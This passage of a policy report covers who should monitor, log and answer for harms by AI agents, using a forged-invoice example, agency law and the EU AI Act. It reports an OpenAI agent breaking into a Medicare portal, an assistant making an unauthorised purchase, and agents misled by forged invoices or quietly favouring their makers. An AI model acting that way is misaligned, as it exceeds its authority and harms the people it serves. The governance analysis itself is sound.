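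The privacy objection to reporting Van Rootselaar hardly applies here. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the agent, so reporting the break-in would not have betrayed a customer's confidence. OpenAI also wouldn't have had to predict anybody's behaviour, because the break-in had already happened. The owner of the portal needed to know about the weakness before someone else exploited it. A duty to warn the victims of a company's own agents is therefore much easier to justify than a duty to report customers, and it could come with a short deadline.

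A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent an email about a break-in at a government agency to a public inbox, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. To avoid such delays, governments could name a contact for AI incidents, and companies could report them by phone.

### What banks have to report

Banks already have a duty to report customers they suspect. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit an offence if they fail to report money laundering that they know about or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect. Their reports go to the National Crime Agency. American banks report to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. US law protects them from being sued over a report and forbids them to tell the customer about it.

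A similar system for AI companies would have some advantages over calling the local police. Specialists could compare reports from several companies before anyone visited a user's home, which would partly address OpenAI's concern that such visits can be distressing. They might also notice when someone banned by one company was still using another's service.

But a bank reports payments, whereas a chatbot company would report what people write, which may be fantasy or a cry for help. Because the law penalizes banks for failing to report and protects them when they do, they report heavily to be safe. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year. AI companies under the same rules would probably report many harmless people, who would never learn of it and so couldn't correct a mistake. A narrower duty, limited to threats to life and subject to regular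 outside checks on a sample of reports, would reduce the number of reports without leaving the threshold entirely to the company.

### The incentive not to look

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the warning signs in Van Rootselaar's conversations. The claim is stronger because OpenAI had flagged the account and discussed it. A host that never scanned its customers' messages could say it knew nothing. If the duty to act covers only what a company actually knows, companies that scan messages take on more legal risk than those that don't, and a promise to keep no logs protects the seller as well as the customer.

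Online services faced the same incentive in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried, because it neither knew about them nor had reason to. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy, a CompuServe rival, as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Services could reasonably conclude that moderating exposed them to liability. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that moderate in good faith.

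Some laws still tie the duty to act to actual knowledge. American online services must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but the statute doesn't require them to search for it. Lawmakers had a good reason for this, since compulsory searches would amount to government surveillance of private messages. But it also lets a service avoid making reports by not looking.

The Australian government hadn't noticed the Medicare breach and might never have heard of it if OpenAI hadn't searched its old records. A heavy penalty for what the search uncovered would discourage the next company from searching, and the public could lose such discoveries. A penalty for the four weeks of silence afterwards wouldn't discourage searches, because a company could avoid it by reporting promptly.

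Scanning for abuse creates legal risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic do it anyway because abuse damages their business and reputation. A small host that sells cheap access to open-weight models has less reputation to protect and may attract customers by promising not to scan.

### What a company could reasonably have known

One answer is to hold companies responsible for what they could reasonably have known, much as British law does with bank staff. A host that checked nothing would then be responsible for what ordinary checks would have found, so it would gain nothing by not checking.

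The test gives sensible results in some cases. OpenAI could reasonably have found the Medicare breach sooner, because it controlled the agent and had the records. The test would clear a host that processed the forged invoice, but not the wholesaler, which had the right account number on file. The test would add little to the decision about Van Rootselaar's first account, which OpenAI already knew about. It would matter more for her second account, where a court could ask whether ordinary methods for recognising banned users would have found her.

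The test also has serious problems. Everything a customer writes passes through the host's servers, so after a disaster a lawyer can argue that the host could have known almost anything. Messages that seemed ambiguous when they were sent can look like an obvious warning after a shooting. Hosts that feared such arguments might monitor everyone closely, which would bring back the surveillance that the limits on access were meant to prevent. The burden would also be heaviest for small hosts, and some would close, leaving customers with fewer to choose from.

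A regulator could reduce these problems by deciding in advance what counts as reasonable. It could list a few severe harms, the checks that hosts of different sizes must run for them, and the customers, such as hospitals, for whom hosts may run the checks without storing anything. A company that ran the checks properly but still missed a harm would have a defence. Chan and colleagues cite American precedents for rewarding good practice. Companies that comply with a standard for removing identities from health data can have their fines or audits reduced, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shielding companies that follow best practices from private lawsuits.

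Such a defence could tempt companies to run the listed checks and ignore everything else, so it should not cover a company that already has a warning from its own staff, a user or another company. OpenAI's staff had such a warning in June 2025. Under this rule, they would have had to justify their decision however good the company's scanning was.

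## Principles for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A company can act on a warning only if somebody has built the system that produces warnings and switched it on. Every oversight measure therefore involves four duties, and different parties may have them. For the purchasing agent's log, they are:

- building it, which means writing the logging software;
- running it, which means switching it on, storing the records and keeping it working;
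- acting on it, which means reading the log or its alerts and stopping or correcting the agent;
- answering for harm, which means bearing the loss, or compensating whoever bore it, when the agent pays a fraudster.

People who argue over whether a company is "responsible" often mean different duties. OpenAI had built and was running the system that flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Its critics say it failed to act, and the lawsuits concern whether it must answer for the deaths. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can build a safety measure into what it publishes but can't run the measure or act on the results.

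### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, each can blame the others. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Writing about governments, Thompson argued for judging each person by whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and had a choice, rather than following the usual practice of blaming whoever is in charge or everybody together.

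A company that publishes an open-weight model might say that a competitor would soon have published a similar one. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this kind of excuse because every competitor could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. However, whether a competitor would soon have published a similar model does affect how much harm the company would have prevented by keeping its own private.

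Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to say who is responsible for "AI fraud", but much easier to say who is responsible for paying an account that differed from the one on file, or for publishing a model without checking whether text in an invoice could make it ignore its instructions.

Even so, the blame that individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm. Thompson's remedy is to name, in advance, people who must watch for faults in how an organisation works and get them fixed. This involves more people, but gives them precise duties. It is difficult to find overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable. At the wholesaler, the person who best understands the payment software is probably the one who wrote it, and so is not independent.

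### Six principles

In 2001 the political philosopher David Miller asked how to decide who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He was concerned with poverty and suffering, but a similar question arises on a smaller scale when a business loses money through an AI agent.

The contribution principle assigns the duty to remedy a harm to those who helped cause it. The capacity principle assigns it to those best able to help, so a strong swimmer should rescue a child whom someone else pushed into a river. Miller considers both principles together with other connections, including whether a party benefited.

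The philosopher Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, states that caused suffering elsewhere may not have to remedy it. The same could happen with AI. If a bank refunded the wholesaler because it could easily afford to, the wholesaler would recover its money, but whoever built a careless agent would have no new reason to improve it. Yet assigning responsibility only to those who contributed to the harm could leave a victim with nothing if they had no money. Brooks quotes Miller as insisting on an answer because it is "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue.

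Control and knowledge correspond to Thompson's question of whether a person acted freely and knowingly. A party without control could not have acted differently. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and a manager can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. The wholesaler could not have predicted this particular email, but anyone who automates payments should expect forged invoices.

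Under the benefit principle, whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. The last principle, an economic one, places the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the least expense. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for it in 1970. The case for making hosting companies responsible relies on a version of this idea.

For the forged invoice, the principles give these answers. They leave out the fraudster, who owes the whole sum if anyone can find them.

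| Principle | 1. Developer's own product | 2. Closed model on a cloud platform | 3. Open-weight model on an inference host | 4. Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Developer, wholesaler | Developer, platform, wholesaler | Developer, host, wholesaler | Developer, wholesaler |
| Capacity to pay | Developer | Platform, developer | Depends on the size of the host and developer | Developer, if it is large |
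| Control over the payment | Developer | Wholesaler; the platform could withhold the model's reply | Wholesaler; the host could withhold the model's reply | Wholesaler |
| Knowledge of the right account number | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler |
| Benefit | Developer, wholesaler | Developer, platform, wholesaler | Host, wholesaler; developer only indirectly | Wholesaler; developer only indirectly |
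| Cheapest cost avoider | Developer, using the wholesaler's supplier list | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler |

Under most of the principles, the developer bears a large share of the responsibility in arrangement 1. In arrangement 4, the agent could not have existed without the developer's model, but the developer had no way to see or stop the payment.

### The developer that contributed much and controls nothing

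Part of this conflict disappears when we separate what happens before publication from what happens after. The developer controlled everything about the model before publishing it and gave up that control on purpose, so it can't plead lack of control as a company that never had any could. It is therefore reasonable to hold the developer responsible for careless choices before release, but not for everything that users do afterwards.

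Jenkins and colleagues call for research on when the duties to monitor, intervene and compensate should pass from one party to another. For open weights, whoever runs the copy becomes responsible for running a measure and acting on its results. The developer remains responsible for building in sensible protections, because this has to happen before release. The developer should also repair faults, but it can only publish a fix, since users decide whether to install it, as Tse and colleagues note.

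The dispute is therefore mainly about who answers for harm, and one difficulty is proving who caused it. Suppose three strangers modified the model before the wholesaler downloaded it. The fault could come from the original or from any of the changes. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005) considers people who accept that principle but don't know how much they contributed, and notes that courts handle such uncertainty with rules about evidence and the burden of proof. One sensible rule for AI would place the burden on the party that could most easily have kept the evidence. The developer would have to show what it tested before release, and the wholesaler what its agent did.

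A rule based only on control would also give developers a reason to publish their weights, since they could face heavy liability for a hosted product and none for open weights. But if developers had to answer for every later use, a university that earns nothing from its model might stop publishing, while a large company could absorb the cost. Holding developers liable for carelessness before release avoids both extremes, although courts would need a standard for careful testing.

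### What it costs to build logging once

Under the cheapest-cost-avoider principle, the wholesaler should be responsible for detecting the forged invoice, because it can compare two account numbers more cheaply than anybody else. The developer should be responsible for providing logging software, because it would be wasteful for every business to write its own. A file of weights can't keep a log, so the developer of an open model would have to build logging into the software it supplies for running the model.

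Suppose, with invented figures, that building logging once costs the developer 200,000. If each of 5,000 deployers built its own at 2,000, the total would be 10 million, or 50 times as much. Suppose also that each copy that keeps the log avoids 100 of losses a year. If a share *k* of the copies keep it, the developer's work pays for itself within a year when

*k* × 5,000 × 100 ≥ 200,000,

which means that *k* must be at least 0.4. Open release therefore breaks even in a year when 40% of the copies, or 2,000, keep the log. If the log goes on working for a second year without further expense, 20% is enough. If keeping it costs each deployer 25 a year in storage, the net benefit falls to 75 and the one-year threshold rises to about 53%.

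If customers couldn't switch off the log, a host would have the full 5,000 from the start and recover the cost in less than five months.

The comparison with 10 million exaggerates what the developer saves, because most deployers would not build their own log. A deployer that spent 2,000 to avoid losses of 100 a year would need 20 years to recover the money. Without the developer's log, most would therefore have none. The developer's log would prevent up to 500,000 of losses a year, but the deployers would get the savings. Split equally among them, its cost would be only 40 each, but a developer that gives its model away may have no way to collect it.

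The calculation also assumes that the deployers who remove the log are no more dangerous than those who keep it, but those most likely to remove it may also be the most likely to do harm. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 deployers would each cause losses of 8,000 a year that the log could prevent, and the rest about 20 each. The average is still about 100. If only those 50 remove the log, 99% of the copies keep it, but it prevents only about 100,000 of losses a year, or half of what it cost to build. The share of copies that keep a safeguard can therefore be a misleading measure of its value.

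A single person can also remove the logging for many others by passing on an altered version.

Logging by default is still worthwhile because it can help prevent accidents. An honest wholesaler benefits from a log, and many firms never change their software's default settings. But even if a criminal running a model at home left the log in place, it would not stop them, because nobody else could read it. Developers should therefore leave out losses from deliberate misuse when they estimate the benefits of logging, unless they have reason to think the log would prevent those losses.

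### What agency law adds

Long before AI, people delegated work to others whose conduct they couldn't fully watch. Agency law governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2025) uses it as an analogy for analysing AI agents, not as law that already applies to them. Much of the analysis draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules.

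Human agents must make reasonable efforts to tell their principals facts that matter to the work, and must sometimes ask when instructions are unclear. A bookkeeper who notices that a regular supplier has a new account number should mention it. The wholesaler would want the same from its AI purchasing agent, but Kolt cautions that researchers can't easily determine what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. A fixed rule that holds the payment when an account number changes is more dependable than an instruction to mention anything important.

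Agency law also covers sub-agents. A human agent can generally appoint one only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. By analogy, if the purchasing agent handed its payments to another program, the wholesaler would want to have approved this beforehand. But software can't compensate anybody, so responsibility for the other program's conduct has to pass to a person or company.

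The usual ways of keeping agents honest have a similar weakness. A principal can share profits with a human agent, or threaten to sue or dismiss them. Kolt doubts that such incentives work on software that doesn't care about money or its reputation. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, as when the purchasing agent paid the fraudster without trying to cheat the wholesaler.

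The most useful lesson is that a principal can be liable for its own negligence in choosing, training, keeping or supervising an agent, even when the agent acted outside its authority. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The wholesaler might then be liable for letting untested software make payments, and the developer for training it badly.

Applying another rule of agency law to AI could let companies escape liability by not controlling their systems, because a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Kolt instead proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This combines control, knowledge and capacity, but the choice is hard when the party best able to prevent the harm is not the one best able to remedy it. In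 arrangement 4, for example, the wholesaler could have prevented the loss, but a large developer could more easily pay for it.

The law holds human specialists to a higher standard, and Kolt also warns about doing the same with specialised agents. Large companies might avoid making them and leave that work to smaller firms with fewer resources. A wholesaler might then have to choose between a general-purpose agent from a careful company and a specialised purchasing agent from a careless one.

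Human agents also owe loyalty to their principals. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that developers and deployers of consumer agents should owe this duty to users, especially in areas such as finance and health. They worry about agents that quietly favour their makers. Amazon, for example, doesn't tell shoppers how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. A purchasing agent that steered the wholesaler towards suppliers who paid the developer a commission would raise the same problem.

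The researchers argue that disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because users may never see the options the agent passed over. Loyalty has limits too, since an agent that simply served its user would also serve a fraudster. In arrangement 4, the wholesaler deploys the agent itself, so only the developer could owe the wholesaler loyalty, and the developer doesn't know the wholesaler exists. The developer could still avoid training the model to favour particular suppliers.

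### Two early divisions of the work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) was one of the first papers to divide responsibility for AI agents in detail. In one of its examples, a user asks an AI assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have not let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

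Their paper sets out seven practices, and most of them involve more than one party:

| Practice | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Check that the agent suits the task | Deployer or user |
| Limit its actions and require approval for risky ones | Developer, deployer and user |
| Give it cautious default behaviour | Developer, with the deployer |
| Show what it did and why | Deployer |
| Monitor it automatically | Deployer or user |
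| Make its actions traceable to a person | Outside services, by demanding identification |
| Make sure that somebody can stop it | Deployer, with the compute provider as a backup |

The list of practices is strongest on building and running agents. Shavit and colleagues note that approval helps only if the person approving has enough information, so the wholesaler's staff would need to see the old account number beside the new one. But the practices don't include ways to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, which the researchers expected to be a serious challenge.

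OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls for at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated. It doesn't specify which one, and it stresses that the answer may depend on the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient who uses a consumer app, where more might fall on the app's maker. OpenAI would be the developer, and often a deployer, in many such cases, so it had an interest in how others answered the question.

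Deployers might neglect monitoring because it is expensive. If a company checks everything its agent writes with a second copy of the same model, its running costs can double, and competitors that check less can undercut it. A common standard for monitoring would remove that advantage.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) after a workshop with the code-sharing platform GitHub. The paper divides 15 measures among four kinds of company: those that train models, those that adapt them, those that host them, and those that build applications. Model developers have a leading role in 12 of the measures, application developers in six, hosts in five and adapters in one. Users lead none, although a business that builds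 its own agent, as the wholesaler did, would count as an application developer.

Some of the developer's tasks, such as writing licence terms and building durable safeguards, now look less workable than they once did, while staged release has held up better. Srikumar and colleagues had warned about weak enforcement and safeguards that don't last. They also distinguished reckless use, which better guidance can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may require protection elsewhere in society.

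The guidance divides responsibility least well on monitoring. Developers and application developers lead it and hosts only support them, although the guidance also urges hosts that run models to monitor them directly. For open weights, hosts should lead, because an inference host can read the prompts and the developer can't. A clearer assignment in 2024 might not have made hosts screen more consistently, since the guidance was voluntary, but it would have given customers a standard to ask hosts to meet. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (November 2024) kept the principle of spreading the work across several companies.

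### Who should do what in each arrangement

The principles are easier to reconcile when each is applied to the duty it suits. The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should build the oversight measure, so that the same work isn't repeated 5,000 times. Whoever controls the system should run the measure, and whoever has the relevant facts and the power to intervene should act on the results. Responsibility for harm depends mainly on each party's contribution, control and knowledge. Ability to pay matters most when the other principles would leave a victim without help.

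The table below applies this reasoning to the purchasing agent. "Developer" means whoever trained the model, so the wholesaler's own programming appears under "User". Each cell gives a reason, and "disputed" marks the cells where reasonable people disagree. The main disputes are over whether inference hosts should screen every customer, how long companies should keep records, whether protections that users can remove are worth building, and how much an open-weight developer should pay for later harm.

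| Arrangement | Measure | Developer | Deployer | User (the wholesaler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's own product | Identifier | Build in signing, because one design serves every customer | Same company: sign requests, because they leave its servers | Give the bank a contact, because it knows its own staff |
| | Monitoring | Build the payment check, because every customer needs one | Same company: run the check and hold suspect payments, because it controls the agent | Supply account numbers and answer warnings, because it knows its suppliers |
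| | Log | Build a log that customers can export, because they can't add their own | Same company: keep the log, because it holds the records (disputed: for how long) | Review the log, because it will notice errors that others miss |
| | Loss | Pay for faults in the product, because it built the whole agent | Same company: pay if its check failed, because it controlled the payment (disputed: how much) | Bear the rest, because it chose which payments needed approval |
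| 2. Closed model on a cloud platform | Identifier | None, because its model doesn't contact the bank | None, because the request leaves the wholesaler's software | Build and send it, because its software contacts the bank |
| | Monitoring | Supply misuse filters, because it knows the model's weaknesses | Run the filters and pass on warnings, because it processes the prompts | Compare account numbers and hold payments, because its software makes them |
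| | Log | None, unless it receives the prompts | Preserve its records after a loss, because they can confirm the user's (disputed: privacy) | Log emails, model requests and bank replies, because only it handles all three |
| | Loss | Pay for faults it knew about and hid, because users couldn't discover them | Pay for failures in its own service, because it controls that service | Bear most of it, because it built the payment step |
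| 3. Open-weight model on an inference host | Identifier | Mark the weights, because copies are hard to trace (disputed: people can remove the mark) | None, because the request leaves the wholesaler's software | Build and send it, because its software contacts the bank |
| | Monitoring | Publish filters with the weights, because building them once is cheapest | Screen for serious misuse by default, because it sees every prompt (disputed: cost and privacy) | Compare account numbers and hold payments, because its software makes them |
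| | Log | Supply logging that is on by default, because building it once is cheapest (disputed: people can remove it) | Offer logs and state how long it keeps them, because customers can't tell otherwise | Log emails, model requests and bank replies, because only it handles all three |
| | Loss | Pay for careless release, because it controlled the model until then (disputed: how much) | Pay for failures in its own service, because it controls that service | Bear most of it, because it built the payment step |
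| 4. Open-weight model on own machines | Identifier | Mark the weights, because copies are hard to trace (disputed: people can remove the mark) | Same firm as the user: sign requests, because it runs the agent | Give the bank a contact, because no outside deployer can |
| | Monitoring | Test tampered versions and publish filters, because it can't step in later | Same firm as the user: run the filters, because nobody else can | Compare account numbers and hold payments, because its software makes them |
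| | Log | Supply logging that is on by default, because building it once is cheapest (disputed: people can remove it) | Same firm as the user: store the log, because no other company has one | Review the log, because nobody else can |
| | Loss | Pay for careless release, because it controlled the model until then (disputed: it had no control over the payment) | Same firm as the user: bear the cost of running the agent badly, because it alone ran it | Bear most of it, because it built the payment step and knew the right account number |

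## How current rules divide the duties

The law already assigns some of these duties, though rarely for an agent that pays invoices. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Some of these systems are parts of products that other EU safety laws cover. Others have a sensitive purpose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can have a loan. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, so if the wholesaler's agent does nothing else, the Act probably doesn't require anyone to log its activity or check its payments.

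If the wholesaler also used the same agent to sort job applications for its warehouse, the high-risk duties would cover the agent because recruitment is on the list. This would be so even though the model, the software and the machines had not changed.

Products sold for any office task are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft, a developer that sells its own agent product, as in arrangement 1, might owe high-risk duties even when a customer uses the agent only to pay invoices.

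### What applies now and what waits until 2027

The high-risk duties have not started yet. Those for the listed purposes were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July. The dates below come from a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

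| Duty | Start | Systems or models already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Same date |
| Providers mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
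| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |

The last column matters for open weights because a downloaded model stays the same until its owner alters it, while a hosted product may change whenever its developer replaces the model. A company that starts using an agent to sort job applicants in November 2027 will owe the high-risk duties only if the system's design later changes significantly. Copies that nobody updates could therefore remain exempt from those duties longest. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

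The Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who builds and who runs the high-risk measures

For high-risk systems, the Act separates the duty to build a measure from the duty to run it. The provider must design the system to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The records must help people identify risks, the provider track the system after sale, and the organisation using the system monitor it. The instructions must explain, where relevant, how that organisation can collect, store and interpret the logs.

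The provider must also make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system should be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. The provider can build these measures in or specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer in the Act, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

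The provider and the user must each keep the logs under their own control, generally for at least six months. Cloud platforms keep prompts for some models for only 30 days. Six months of logs would easily have covered the weeks before the wholesaler noticed its loss, but this duty would apply to the agent's work on job applications and probably not to its payments.

The words "under their control" also determine who has the evidence. In arrangement 1 the developer controls the logs, so it must keep them, while the wholesaler may control none. The authorities can ask the developer for the logs, but the article on log-keeping gives the wholesaler no right to a copy, so the wholesaler depends on what the product lets it export.

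### Whether the overseers know enough

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this scheme relies on people to oversee agents without giving them what they need to do it. The provider must design oversight measures, but they read the Act as not clearly requiring the organisation using the system to put complicated ones into practice. That organisation has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if necessary, which they regard as passive observation.

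The text can be read more strictly. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the user must follow them. Article 26 also leaves the user free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that the user will implement those measures. A provider could therefore strengthen the duty by writing specific instructions. For example, "Two people must review every rejected application" would leave the user much less discretion than "ensure appropriate oversight".

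The company that builds the agent has to help people interpret outputs and detect failures, which can require detailed knowledge of how the underlying model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are too general to provide that knowledge. They also doubt that a person can follow an agent in real time, or that a stop button helps much once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending money.

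How serious the gap is depends on where the fault comes from. If the model rates applicants with foreign names lower, the wholesaler would want to know what the developer tested, which it can't learn from its own records. If the agent pays the wrong account, the missing fact is in the wholesaler's supplier file, and no disclosure by the developer would help. With open weights, the wholesaler can test the model as closely as it likes but may receive less documentation.

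Regulators could have the same problem. The Act relies mainly on what providers report before a system reaches the market and on periodic updates, so Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information in a central body such as the Commission's AI Office. At the end of 2025 the office had 125 staff for all its work, while METR, which focuses on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30.

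Supervision is also split. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a company or group that provides both the model and the system, with some exceptions. That would cover the developer in arrangement 1, though the wholesaler using the product would still answer to a national authority. In the other arrangements, a national authority would supervise the system the wholesaler built, and the AI Office would supervise the model inside it. A national authority investigating why the agent rejected an applicant might therefore need the AI Office's help to find out whether the model was at fault.

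### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties, even if it writes no software, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The wholesaler would become the provider of a high-risk system if it bought an ordinary office agent and used it to sort job applications.

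The original provider then loses that status for the system. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must still supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues say this kind of information is missing.

The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious company will probably put that sentence in its terms. A customer that ignored it would have all the provider's duties and no right to the original provider's help. The exception is fair to a company whose product was never suitable for recruitment, but it also lets a company with a suitable product avoid the work. The draft guidelines are stricter about disclaimers, but they deal with a different question,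 whether the original product was itself high-risk.

A separate test applies to people who modify a model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. The new provider's duties would cover only the modification.

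The wholesaler could train a model on its old invoices for years without coming near that limit. This is sensible, because a small firm can't document how somebody else trained a model. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing, so by the Commission's measure someone who publishes the modified model for millions to download is not its provider. The Commission describes the limit as indicative, so it could decide otherwise in a particular case, but someone reading the guidelines would not expect to have any duties.

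### How far the open-source exemptions reach

The Act has two open-source exemptions, one for systems and one for models.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source systems covers software such as the OpenClaw agent. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone offers them or puts them into service for a high-risk or prohibited purpose, or they fall under the disclosure and marking rules. Developers of a free agent have very few duties while people use it for errands, but a company that turns it into a recruitment tool can't rely on the exemption. A private person who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has no duties as a user.

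The exemption for models is narrower. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if its licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

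The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 restrict the exemption further. A developer loses it by charging for the model, limiting it to research or excluding large companies. Meta's licences for Llama have required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so they probably wouldn't qualify. A developer can still set reasonable safety restrictions, such as forbidding dangerous uses, and keep the exemption.

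Neither documentation exemption covers models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether the weights are open or closed, though protecting weights against theft means little once anyone can download them.

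### Monitoring an open model after release

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that signatories combine testing with scenarios, harm estimates and monitoring after release, and must not deploy a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

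Under the Code, developers should keep monitoring open models. Its examples include several methods a developer can use without running the model: collecting user feedback, setting up channels for reporting incidents, offering rewards for finding flaws, and watching software repositories, malware collections, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. The Code also mentions analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, which a developer can do only for copies it hosts itself.

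An open-weight developer can therefore satisfy the Code with the methods left to it. But if monitoring reveals something serious, the developer can't recall the copies that people already have. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system and, in some circumstances, have online services restrict access to an API. Neither power would affect weights on a private machine.

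Since the Code is voluntary, some developers of open models may not follow it. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A developer that does not sign still has the Act's duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

### Telling people and marking content

Some duties do apply to the invoice agent. Providers and users of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus made clear that they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The wholesaler should presumably teach its purchasing staff that an agent may act on a forged email, but no rule explicitly requires this.

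Article 50 requires a provider to design any system meant to deal directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. So if the agent emails a supplier's sales staff, they should be told it is AI. This is the developer's job in arrangement 1 and probably the wholesaler's in the others, because there the wholesaler built the agent. Makers of business platforms have generally left disclosure to their customers, but since 2 August 2026 a provider serving the EU can't leave it entirely to them.

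Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as that is technically feasible. Standard editing help is exempt. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes. Companies that publish AI-written text to inform the public on important matters must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

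Tse and colleagues consider content labelling unenforceable for open-weight models, because whoever runs a model can leave out or remove the watermark. The fraudster who forged the invoice would do so, though the wholesaler would probably keep the mark because it has no reason to hide its use of AI.

Article 50 is about people who deal with AI or come across its output. It doesn't require an agent to identify itself to another company's software, so agent identifiers remain voluntary, and the bank could lawfully receive a payment request with no sign that software had sent it.

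### The open-weight arrangements under EU law

The recruitment job shows most clearly where the Act's division of duties fails for open weights. In arrangements 3 and 4, the wholesaler builds and uses the system, so it is both provider and user. It must design the logs and the stop button, write the technical documentation, assess its own compliance, register the system, supervise it and keep the records. The Digital Omnibus lets small firms use a simplified documentation form and proportionate quality procedures, but the work is still considerable for a company that only wanted help with job applications.

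A company that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model needs information about the model to meet its duties, but the EU AI Act is inconsistent about whether the model's developer must provide it. Article 25 requires the company to sign a written agreement with the model's supplier, setting out the information, technical access and other help it will get. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model must therefore apparently agree terms with companies it has never heard of. Yet if the model carries no systemic risk, the same developer is exempt from preparing information for companies that build on it.

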